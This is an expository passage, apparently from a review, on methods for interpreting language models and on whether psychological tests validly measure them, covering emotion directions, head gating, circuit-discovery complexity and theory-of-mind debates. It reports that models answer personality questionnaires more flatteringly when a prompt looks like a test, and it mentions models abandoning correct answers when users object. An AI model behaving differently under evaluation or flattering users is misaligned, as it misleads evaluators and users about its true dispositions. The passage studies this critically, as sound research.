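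Sofroniew and colleagues studied directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two main dimensions along which these directions varied correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant (r = 0.81) and how intense (r = 0.66) the emotions are. Psychologists have long organised emotions by pleasantness and intensity, but the researchers do not find the match surprising, because the statistics of emotion words alone might produce it.

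Another of their tests is more directly relevant to Keeman's objection. They changed only the dose in a message from someone who has taken Tylenol and feels great. The direction for "terrified" was more active at 8,000 mg, a dangerous dose, than at 1,000 mg, though nothing in the message expressed fear.

To test whether the directions affect behaviour, they had Claude choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and gave each activity an Elo score, as in chess. Steering towards "blissful" while Claude read about an activity raised its score by an average of 212 points, and steering towards "hostile" lowered it by an average of 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that gained 212 points would be chosen over a previously equal one 77% of the time. Across 35 emotions, the directions that better predicted Claude's preferences also tended to change them more (r = 0.85).

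Unlike a swap, steering can put a network in a state it would never reach by itself, so it shows what a direction can do more clearly than what it normally does. Sofroniew and colleagues also stress that their results do not imply Claude feels anything. They could do the study because they work at Anthropic. Since Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, outsiders cannot repeat the study on the same model, although they can repeat Shou and Guan's experiments on the models used there.

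### Looking for functional regions

Researchers use swaps to test a hypothesis they already have. Andrew Nam and colleagues at Princeton wanted to find the important parts of a model without starting from a hypothesis. Nam told Ananthaswamy that scientists think of the brain as separate functional regions rather than as a mass of neurons, and that his group wanted to look at language models the same way. They chose attention heads as the regions. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, has 1,024 heads, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations of heads switched on or off, far too many to try.

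In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) test a model's attention heads together instead of one by one. They multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and leave the model's weights unchanged. A program adjusts all the gates at once to make the right answers more probable. If a head has no effect on the task, its gate could end up at any value, so the researchers fit the gates twice, once with a slight pressure toward 1 and once with a slight pressure toward 0.

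| Gate under pressure to open | Gate under pressure to close | Role of the head |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Helps with the task |
| Closed | Closed | Interferes with the task |
| Open | Closed | Irrelevant |

In four Llama models, about a quarter of the attention heads helped on tests of syntax and common sense, and about half helped with mathematics. But the results changed when the researchers repeated the fitting from different starting points. Across all tasks, 84% of heads helped or interfered in at least one of ten runs. On syntax, no more than 1.5% of the heads in any model helped in every run. The results for mathematics were more consistent, with 18% to 38% of heads helping in every run.

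The comparison with brain regions therefore holds only in part. Many different sets of heads seem sufficient for the same task, and what a head contributes depends on which others are active. Other components can sometimes take over for a missing one, so studies that remove one component at a time can make an important part seem unimportant. The method did agree with more targeted experiments, however. When Nam and colleagues repeated the swaps of Yang and colleagues on a smaller Llama model, the heads identified by the swaps also tended to have high scores for helping.

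The researchers also looked for heads that serve one purpose and not another. A model can learn that it should give plurals either from an instruction or from examples in the prompt. Nam and colleagues used five tasks to fit gates that would preserve one of these abilities and destroy the other, then tested the gates on a sixth task, giving plurals. With gates meant to preserve learning from examples, accuracy fell only from 98% to 92% when the prompt gave examples, but from 98% to zero when it gave an instruction.

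The reverse intervention was less clean, since gates meant to preserve accuracy with instructions also reduced it to 21%. Neuropsychologists take it as evidence that two abilities are separate when some damage impairs the first but spares the second, and other damage does the opposite. Both sets of gates preserved the intended ability well in only two of the six tasks, translating into French and forming the past tense. The gates also show only which heads matter, not what those heads compute.

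### Lessons from neuroscience and psychology

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) think that interpretability researchers too often stop after finding a component that affects behaviour, without explaining how it does so. They cite a study of a GPT model in which locating the layers that carried a fact did not reveal where to edit the model to change that fact. Similarly, neuroscientists knew for a long time which brain circuits were involved in speech, but understood what each part did only after someone proposed a sequence of steps for the circuits to carry out.

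Their remedy is to work at all of Marr's levels and use the findings at each to narrow the possibilities at the others. By this standard, the study of beliefs is the most complete of those above, because it specifies what the model represents, how it uses that information, and which layers are involved. Causal head gating is the least complete, though it could help researchers decide where to look.

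Vilas and colleagues also doubt that researchers can avoid error by working up from the smallest parts without a theory. Neuroscientists who hoped that a full wiring diagram of the brain would explain cognition were disappointed. Researchers already make assumptions when they choose which parts to record and on which tasks, and these assumptions are easier to test when they are explicit. Treating attention heads as regions is one such assumption. Researchers might have found a more orderly division of labour if they had chosen single neurons, directions or whole layers instead.

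Davies and Khakzar are more optimistic. They compare most AI research to behaviourism, and think that methods for looking inside networks can now start a change like the rise of cognitive science in the 1960s. They distinguish semantic interpretation, which identifies what a network represents, from algorithmic interpretation, which determines what operations it performs on those representations. The emotion studies are mainly semantic interpretation, while finding the lookback is algorithmic interpretation. They argue that without both kinds, researchers can apply Marr's algorithmic level to a trained network only trivially, by calling its activations the representation and its whole calculation the algorithm.

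The historical comparison is slightly misleading. The psychologists of the 1960s worked from behaviour, so someone who fits cognitive models to a language model's choices follows their method more closely than someone who swaps activations. But the studies above needed both approaches. Demircan and colleagues, for example, could look for a prediction error only because a cognitive model gave its expected value at each step. Davies and Khakzar regard the two approaches as complementary. The review *How Can Deep Neural Networks Inform Theory in Psychological Science?* goes further and argues that psychologists can learn about human cognition from networks because the mechanisms inside them can be described in psychological terms.

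So far, the evidence for such descriptions comes mostly from small problems, such as patterns of three words and stories with two characters. Vilas and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that methods developed on such problems will work for the complex abilities people most want to understand. A method can also give a convincing but wrong answer on a small problem. Researchers can check for this by applying the method to a system whose workings they already know.

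## Tests on systems whose workings are already known

Researchers can't check an explanation of a large language model against a known answer, but they can do so for a machine that engineers designed or a small network that they trained on a task of their own making. A method that gives a wrong account of such a system deserves little trust on a system that nobody understands. A correct account is weaker evidence for the method, because a language model may work very differently from the test system.

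### A microprocessor studied like a brain

In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. As Brown (2014) retells the argument in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an engineer would trace the parts and draw a circuit diagram, while a biologist would take a hundred radios, remove one transistor from each and note which ones buzzed.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a similar test on the MOS 6502, the microprocessor in the Apple I. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and built a simulation that gives the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. Jonas and Kording used the simulation to start up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour of the chip. This let them collect complete sets of the kinds of data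 that neuroscientists collect from brains.

Engineers know exactly how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out. To add two numbers, it sends them from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard methods from neuroscience would reveal anything like this hierarchy.

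In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated chip, much as neuroscientists study damaged brains, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three video games. About 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, and about as many made no difference. Another 186 were necessary for only one game. Someone who did not know the chip might call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", but they perform simple functions, such as addition, that are not specific to any game.

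Jonas and Kording also compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the pixel that the game had just drawn. A few transistors responded strongly to certain levels of brightness, as some neurons do. But none of the five shown in the paper is directly involved in setting the brightness. Their activity probably varied with brightness because both differed between stages of the game.

Five other analyses had similar problems.

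| Method | Result | What the chip's design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", including one that stores bits | All the transistors are physically of one type |
| Checking which transistors switch on together | Weak correlations between pairs but strong ones across the group, as in brains | Very simple interactions can produce this pattern |
| Averaging the activity in a region | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
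| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | The accumulator also affects the registers, which the method missed in Pitfall |
| Summarising all activity as six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |

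Most of these measurements were accurate. They missed the chip's organisation because none of the methods looked for parts made of smaller parts. A transistor's role depends on the gate it belongs to, and the gate's role depends on the adder it belongs to. The games also used only some of the chip's functions, since many of them are never needed while a game is starting up.

Jonas and Kording consider several defences of these methods. One is that the methods may suit brains better than chips because brain areas are more specialised. They reply that the chip should be the easier case, since it has one kind of transistor, no randomness and a clear layout. Another defence is that starting a video game is a bad experiment. Jonas and Kording agree that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had kept repeating a single operation, but neuroscientists can rarely get a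 brain to do that. They also agree that a better theory would have helped, since someone who knew that the chip had adders could have looked for them.

The last two replies are less worrying for AI research. Researchers can give a language model thousands of problems of one kind, and they can start from a hypothesis, as in the studies of three-word patterns and false beliefs. Jonas and Kording did not try a swap expected to produce a particular wrong answer, so their results count mainly against looking for structure without a hypothesis, for example by disabling parts one by one and naming them after whatever stops working.

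### Strong signals and important signals

A chip is also an imperfect test because engineers designed it, whereas a neural network learns its own solution. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on tasks where they knew what each network had to compute. Each network had to report several unrelated features of its input, which were equally important in the sense that each determined one separate output.

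In the simplest experiment, the input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one of these numbers. The hard feature was whether four of the other numbers included an odd number of ones. The networks learned to output both features perfectly on new examples.

The researchers then measured how much of the variation in a network's activations each feature explained. Suppose one unit is at +3 when the first feature is present and −3 when it is absent, while another unit is at +1 or −1 depending on the second feature. If each feature is present half the time, the first explains 9/10 of the variation and the second 1/10. Yet the next layer can read both features without error, because it only has to detect whether each unit's activation is positive.

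The difference was about as large in the real networks. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation in the layer just before the output, and the hard one only around 5%. Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less of the variation than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the networks' outputs were perfectly accurate for both.

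The gap between easy and hard features had two causes. Networks learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to take up more of the variation in a network's activity. There are also more ways to compute a hard feature. To tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on, for example, a network can check that at least one is on and that they are not both on, or check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". The gap disappeared when the researchers made a network learn the hard feature first and counted every pattern of activity related to that feature's four inputs. They could count those patterns only because they already knew which inputs mattered.

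This is a problem for any method that treats a strong signal as an important one. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions along which activations vary most, and researchers often keep only the first few. Lampinen and colleagues could recover the easy feature perfectly from two directions, but they did no better than chance on the hard one until they kept at least four. Sparse autoencoders, like the one used to look for prediction errors in Llama, may have a similar bias, because they are trained to reconstruct activations accurately and leaving out a weak signal reduces that accuracy only slightly.

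Comparisons between systems can also mislead. Representational similarity analysis checks whether two systems treat the same pairs of inputs as similar, and researchers often use it to compare AI models with brains. Two networks that both computed hard features could score as less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. A model and a brain may therefore match closely only because both represent the same simple features strongly, or match poorly even though they compute the same things.

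Interventions gave a more accurate picture. Steering a network along the direction for one feature changed its answer about that feature on every example and left its answers about the other feature unchanged, unless the push was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller push than the easy one. But researchers can only intervene on something they have found, and they usually find it with methods that favour strong signals. Lampinen and colleagues add that a strong intervention on one mechanism can mask the others, making that mechanism look like the only one.

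One recommended check is to describe a system's behaviour as completely as possible and see which parts the known representations explain. In the small networks, someone who had found only the easy feature would soon notice that it did not explain the second output. This check is much harder with a language model, because nobody can list everything it does.

The bias towards easy features is common but not universal, so researchers can't correct for it with a fixed formula. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, even though colour was easier and they had learned it first. When the pictures contained three objects instead of one, the same type of network favoured colour and texture. Strong signals are still worth studying, since the easy feature did determine one of the outputs, but weaker signals aren't necessarily noise.

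### Simplified stand-ins

Researchers often replace part of a network with a simpler version they can understand, then check that the replacement gives the same answers. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested how far this check can be trusted.

The researchers trained small transformers on strings of brackets such as "([]{})", with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unclosed. They simplified the attention step that finds this bracket and compared the simplified network's predictions with the original's.

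One stand-in kept only the four strongest dimensions of the numbers used in that step. It agreed with the original almost every time on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements the original was still almost perfect, but the stand-in often gave different answers, so someone who relied on the stand-in would have expected failures that did not happen.

Another stand-in erred in the opposite direction. It attended only to the bracket with the highest score, whereas the original network spread some of its attention over others. On strings nested more deeply than those in training, the original was right about 75% of the time and the stand-in did slightly better, so relying on the stand-in would have made the network seem more dependable than it was.

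The first stand-in seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which was enough for familiar strings, but lost finer distinctions. This fits the experiments on easy and hard features, because a feature that matters only in unusual cases is likely to be rare, difficult or both, and therefore weak.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that predicted the next character of computer code. The models were trained on Java, and their simplified versions matched them less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was larger for tasks that require precision, such as repeating a name from earlier in the program. But there was no clear gap for more deeply nested Java, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues to which bracket comes next. All these models were small, and the researchers simplified only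 one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger errors.

A cognitive model fitted to an AI system's choices is also a simplified stand-in for that system. Predicting held-out choices from the same task tests only whether the two agree under familiar conditions. A program that describes how a language model plays rock-paper-scissors would face a harder test if it had to predict the language model's moves against a kind of opponent not used in the fitting.

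### Different theories with the same behaviour

Better data can expose a bad stand-in, but sometimes two theories predict exactly the same behaviour. John Anderson made this argument in 1978, before he developed rational analysis. Psychologists were then debating whether people store mental images as something like pictures or sentences. Anderson argued that behaviour only tests a representation together with the process that uses it. A theorist can change the representation and still predict the same behaviour by adjusting the process to compensate.

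Suppose one program stores numbers in decimal and adds them column by column, while another stores them as Roman numerals, converts them to decimal to add, and converts the result back. Both give 95 for 36 + 59 and agree on every other sum. The same method works for any representation that can be converted into another and back without losing information.

Errors could still distinguish the programs. If the memory sometimes loses a symbol, the first program will return 3 or 8 instead of 38. The second, which stores XXXVIII, will return 28, 33 or 37. Timing could also help, since the second program has to do extra work. A theorist could add a step to the first program that imitates these errors and delays, but would have no reason to include it except to save the theory. Critics of Anderson such as Zenon Pylyshyn similarly replied that psychologists can require more from a theory than the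 right answers. Anderson accepted that physiological evidence might settle the matter. For a neural network with public weights, the equivalent is a causal intervention, such as deleting a stored symbol and seeing which number comes out.

Examining a system's internal states does not always reveal what it is computing. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. Each step produces another encrypted number, so the system can add correctly although its internal states look meaningless to anyone without the key. A neural network could in principle do something similar. This kind of encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which may hint that training tends to produce simpler formats.

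The psychologist James Townsend showed in the 1970s that it can be impossible to tell from response times whether a system is serial, handling items one at a time, or parallel, handling them together. Suppose the task is to compare two objects with a target. The serial system compares one and then the other, taking 100 milliseconds on average for each. The parallel system starts both comparisons at once but splits its capacity between them, so each runs at half speed until one finishes, and the other then runs at full speed.

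Suppose also that a comparison's chance of finishing in the next millisecond does not depend on how long it has been running. At half speed, each comparison has half the usual chance, but two are running, so the first still finishes after 100 milliseconds on average. The second then takes another 100 on average. The two systems therefore produce the same distribution of response times, and collecting more response times would not distinguish them.

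A researcher could make one or both objects harder to see, so that each affected comparison takes 50 milliseconds longer. In the serial system, this adds 50 milliseconds for one object and 100 for both. In a parallel system whose comparisons do not share capacity, slowing both adds less than twice as much as slowing one, so the experiment can rule out that kind of system. But the parallel system that shares capacity has the same average times as the serial system, because it has the same total amount of work to do. To tell those two apart, the researcher would have to look inside the system and see whether both comparisons run at once.

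These arguments mean that a theory's success in predicting answers is no reason to believe in its particular representations and steps until someone has tested it against a rival that predicts the same answers. Some theories are still better than others, and each extra kind of evidence eliminates some candidates, just as a question about a good cake helped to separate α from φ in the model of polite speech.

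### How hard it is to find a circuit

Researchers may be unable to find the part of a network they are looking for, even if they can measure and change everything in it. A circuit is a set of a network's components, and the connections between them, that produces some behaviour. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the network's answer without the other components. Researchers usually look for a small sufficient circuit because it is easier to understand.

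Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate the difficulty with a tiny network. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which can be 0 or 1, and six components:

| Component | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | *x*₂ |
| 2 and 3 | *x*₁ |
| 4 and 5 | 1 if the inputs differ, otherwise 0 |
| 6 | 0 |

The network answers 1 if an odd number of components output 1. Components 2 and 3 cancel out, as do 4 and 5, so the answer is always component 1's output, *x*₂. Removing component 1 would make the answer always 0, and removing any other component would leave its partner uncancelled, so each removal changes the answer for some inputs. A researcher who removed components one at a time would therefore conclude that the network needs all five. Yet component 1 is sufficient on its own, and so are components 2 and 4 together. The first circuit copies *x*₂ and the second computes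 it from two other signals, so there are two different correct explanations of how the network could get its answer.

In a network this small, one can try every combination. Larger networks have far too many, as with the attention heads in Llama. A cleverer method might not need to try them all, but Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, proved that finding the smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no method can find that circuit for every network in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Most computer scientists think P = NP is false, but nobody has disproved it.

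Their proof converts another hard problem into a search for a circuit. Given a list of people and their friendships, the problem is to decide whether some group of *k* people are all friends with one another. The researchers show how to build a network with one neuron for each person, one for each friendship and two more. This network has a sufficient circuit of *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)/2 + 2 neurons exactly when such a group exists. For a group of three, the circuit has eight neurons: three for the people, three for their friendships and the two extra ones. A fast way to find small circuits would therefore also solve the friendship problem quickly, and computer scientists already know that problem is NP-hard.

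The researchers also ruled out fast methods that always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, and fast methods that can get within any chosen percentage of its size. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) later showed that the problem remains hard even when the network is shallow. They found similar barriers for several other searches, including the search for a small set of activations to swap.

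They also found that it matters whether a circuit has to work for one known input or for all possible inputs. Researchers can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it, but checking it on all inputs may be impractical, since even 32 yes-or-no inputs have over four billion possible combinations. The all-inputs problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is even harder. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why the stand-ins of Friedman and colleagues failed on new brackets, because researchers can usually test a simplification only on a sample of inputs.

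Looking for a sufficient circuit that contains at least one neuron it needs is less ambitious than looking for the smallest circuit, and it is fast. If the whole network gives the right answer and an empty one does not, a researcher can list the neurons and remove the first half. If the answer is still right, the researcher removes more, and if not, puts some back. Each test halves the part of the list being searched for a point where removing one more neuron makes the answer wrong, so a network with about 1,000 neurons needs about ten tests. The resulting circuit may include many useless neurons, but the researcher knows one that it needs. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automated methods often find circuits of this kind, which would explain why the circuits are useful but seldom as small as possible.

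Worst-case results like these show that any fast method will fail on some networks, but the networks people actually train may not be among them. Programs routinely solve large cases of some NP-hard problems, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that the search for a circuit that works on one input can be translated into a problem for which good programs exist. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) raises a related objection to a proof that machines cannot feasibly learn human-like intelligence from data. He argues that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data, and that such a proof must also consider what a particular learning system tends to learn. Trained networks may likewise have a structure that makes their circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence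 so far is against it, since existing methods often give conflicting results or find circuits that do not behave like the full network.

Researchers can also prove that a circuit stays close to the full network's output for every input within a certain range, not just for those tested. Hadad and colleagues did this using programs that prove facts about neural networks. On image networks commonly used to test such programs, circuits found by ordinary sampling could stop matching the full network after tiny changes to the input. The proofs take a lot of computing time, though, and nobody has shown that they are practical for a large language model.

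A good hypothesis can spare researchers much of the search. Someone who suspects that certain activations represent a carried 1 can test those activations without searching every combination of neurons. Adolfi and colleagues similarly expect workable methods to depend on extra knowledge about the problem or on restrictions on the network's design. But a hypothesis can pass a test and still be incomplete. In the network with six components, a researcher who guessed that components 2 and 4 together compute *x*₂ would confirm the guess, but could easily miss the component that copies *x*₂ directly.

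## Whether tests made for people measure the same thing in machines

A score on a psychological test matters only if it indicates something beyond the test itself. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability or trait it is said to measure. Psychologists look for indirect evidence of this, such as whether scores rise with age as expected and agree with scores on related tests. This evidence comes from people, so it may not apply to a machine that reaches its answers in a way no person would.

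*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gives the example of the mirror test. An experimenter puts a red dot on a child's forehead and shows the child a mirror. A child who touches their own forehead presumably recognises the reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still be valid for children.

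### Why the same score can mean different things

Much of the debate about language models concerns false-belief tests. In a typical story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. To say what Sam believes is in the bag, a child has to set aside what they know and consider what Sam knows.

A language model may have read a test's answers during training, as with famous puzzles. New stories help, but Hu and colleagues warn that developers can keep adding published failures to the training data, which they call "training away". They compare this to a multiplication program that only looks up stored answers. Adding the right answer after every mistake raises its score, but the program still can't multiply. They recommend testing open models, whose weights stay fixed. A model can also answer a new story correctly for the wrong reason. If Anne leaves her fork in the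 kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model could answer that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there.

Small changes to a prompt can matter too. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023), GPT-3.5 completed a sentence about what Sam loves eating, after a story with a transparent bag. The model gave "popcorn" a probability of 58%. With an extra space before one sentence of the prompt, "chocolate" became more likely, at 53%.

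Putting a test into words can change it. Experimenters often act out these stories for children with dolls, and it would be obvious from watching that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag. A written version might need to state this. Hu and colleagues point out that readers expect a writer to have a reason for mentioning something, so they may take the statement as a hint that Sam has to rely on the label.

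A test may also require abilities it is not meant to measure. As models improve, researchers try to find their limits by writing harder stories that have more characters, unfamiliar words or unusual objects. A model may fail because it lost track of the characters or misunderstood an object, so the harder test can be a worse measure of whether it understands beliefs.

Finally, a model may answer differently when a prompt looks like a test. The clearest evidence comes from personality questionnaires.

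### Personality questionnaires

The most common personality questionnaires measure five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People rate how well statements such as "I worry a lot" describe them. Many adjust their answers to make a good impression, a tendency psychologists call social desirability bias.

In *Large language models display human-like social desirability biases in Big Five personality surveys*, Salecha and colleagues (2024) varied how many questions a model saw at once. A long list of questions is more obviously a personality test than a single question is. When the models saw more questions at once, their answers moved towards the socially desirable end of each trait. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, and Llama 3's by 0.98. A shift as large as GPT-4's would move an average person's score above about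 88% of people's.

Shuffling or paraphrasing the questions did not remove the effect. Rewording them so that agreement indicated less of a trait reduced the effect, which means a tendency to agree explains only part of it. Post-training rewards answers that people like, which could produce the effect without any wish to impress. A model that has already given several agreeable answers may also continue the pattern, as GPT-4 may have done with the word lists. Either way, the score depends on how many questions the researcher asks at once.

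A model's extraversion score on a personality test may not measure any single trait. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues found that models often agreed with both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". Psychologists group personality questions into five traits because people's answers within each group rise and fall together. When the researchers prompted models to take on different personalities, the models' answers did not separate into the same five groups.

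In a 2025 paper, Sühr and colleagues call for tests made for AI. They argue that psychologists calibrated the existing tests on people, so a score has no established meaning for an AI system. A test for AI could start from behaviour that matters when people use a model. For example, researchers could measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, then check whether the score predicts flattery in other conversations. They would need to validate new tests too, which is harder with models than with people because many models are variants of the same few.

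### The dispute over theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. The dispute over whether language models have it began in early 2023 with *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), in which Kosinski tested models on 40 false-belief tasks. Some resembled the story of Sam's bag. In others, someone moves an object while another person is away. For example, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 solved 90% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 95%. He suggested that the ability may have emerged as a by-product of learning language. If it had not, he argued, then tests psychologists had used for decades did not measure theory of mind.

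Ullman responded by changing the stories so that the character should no longer hold the false belief. GPT-3.5 still gave the old answer.

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it contains chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it contains chocolate | 98% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her it contains popcorn | Sam believes it contains chocolate | 97% |
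| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it contains chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where John left it | 99% |

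The last change is the most revealing because it barely complicates the story, though it does add that neither man knows what happened while they were away. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than the average score. If a program answers a hundred simple multiplications correctly but can't compute 213 × 261, it probably hasn't learned to multiply. He also rejected Kosinski's dilemma, arguing that we can trust a test for children but distrust it for machines because we know they learn in very different ways.

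Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a model might fail because it did not understand transparency. He compared this to an intelligence test that poorer children failed because they did not know the word "regatta". But he also made his own test stricter in the revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. Each story came with three controls in which the character's belief was true, for example because Sam had looked inside the bag. He then repeated all four versions with the two contents or locations swapped, which made eight stories. A model had to answer all 16 questions about them correctly to solve one task.

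GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski rewrote the stories, and to 20% when he added the controls. Much of its early success therefore did not require tracking beliefs, since a rule such as "the character is always wrong" would have been enough. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%, about the level of six-year-olds in earlier studies. This comparison may underrate GPT-4, because studies of children usually score more leniently. Kosinski counted a task as solved only if all 16 answers were correct, and a model that answered each question correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, would meet that standard only 72% of the time.

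Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, used a wider set of tests and 1,907 human participants. They gave each test to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B in 15 separate conversations. People and all three models got almost perfect scores on ordinary false-belief stories. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints and explaining stories about things like misdirection.

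The exception was faux pas, in which someone offends another person without knowing it. In one story, Lisa tells Jill her curtains are horrible, not knowing Jill has just bought them. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually said that the story did not say, which counted as wrong. LLaMA2 did better than people on this test.

Both results were misleading. When Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or did not know, GPT-4 answered perfectly. It could make the inference but had been too cautious to commit to it, perhaps because of its post-training. The right answer had been "did not know" in every story, so the researchers wrote new stories in which the remark suggested that the speaker knew, or gave no indication. GPT-4's answers changed accordingly. LLaMA2 did not distinguish between these two kinds of story, so it had probably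 scored well by assuming that the speaker did not know.

Strachan and colleagues also gave people altered stories like Ullman's, and people failed on half of the alterations. This weakens Ullman's argument, which assumed that anyone with theory of mind would find such changes trivial. However, Hu and colleagues note that models still did significantly worse than people.

Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, think the two sides of the debate over theory of mind in models have partly been asking different questions. Evidence for it mostly shows that models give the answers people give, while evidence against it mostly concerns whether they reach those answers the way people do. Hu and colleagues recommend designing tests around a theory of the computation. One such test varies what a character sees, wants and believes, and checks whether a model's prediction of the character's next action changes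 as the theory implies.

Later studies moved from stories to games, in which a player has to act on its predictions. Sohail and colleagues replaced rock, paper and scissors with the letters J, Q and Z because language models are biased towards the familiar words. Game scores can also be misleading, as their inspection game shows. When the prompt asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer's move before choosing, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, yet its predictions were worse than chance. DeepSeek also earned more with this prompt, although its predictions were no better than chance. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped by making these models less repetitive.

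Prakash and colleagues traced how Llama looks up what a character believes. More recently, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B that detect when a representation no longer matches the current state of the world. The same heads responded to out-of-date photographs, which involve no beliefs, and to a task with no natural language. So in this model, a false-belief test partly measures a general ability to detect outdated information. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has mechanisms specific to beliefs.

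### Two opposite errors

A careless researcher could have made two opposite errors in interpreting the faux pas test results. Concluding that LLaMA2 understood faux pas would have been anthropomorphism, or reading human traits into a system. Concluding that GPT-4 could not infer what the speaker knew would have been anthropocentric bias, or dismissing an ability because the system exercises it in a non-human way.

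Ullman worries more about anthropomorphism. People see faces in clouds and attribute intentions to the wind, so he thinks researchers should start from a strong presumption that a model lacks theory of mind. Morgan's Canon, a similar rule in the study of animal behaviour, recommends explaining behaviour by simpler mental processes where possible. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, note that the canon may lack justification, but that overlooking simple associations is also a mistake. They suggest testing associative learning and other rival explanations, and building a case from several kinds of evidence.

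Millière and Rathkopf warn against the opposite error, anthropocentric bias, which takes two forms: overlooking an obstacle that hides a model's ability, and assuming that only a human-like method is genuine. Strongly presuming that a model lacks an ability encourages both. Even Ullman's multiplication example can mislead, since most people who know how to multiply can't compute 213 × 261 in their heads either.

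The same kind of experiment can guard against both errors. If a model succeeds, researchers can try a version in which the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, as Strachan and colleagues did with speakers who knew. If the model fails, researchers can remove the suspected obstacle, as Strachan and colleagues did by asking which explanation was more likely.

### Whether AI systems can be theories of the mind

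Some cognitive scientists think researchers should not treat today's AI systems as minds or as theories of the human mind. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues call such systems "decoys" because their resemblance to people gives a distorted picture of human thought. They argue against "makeism", the view that building a mind would be enough to explain it. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation and use computer simulations to explore theories, but they deny that engineers can feasibly recreate human thinking by training a system on data.

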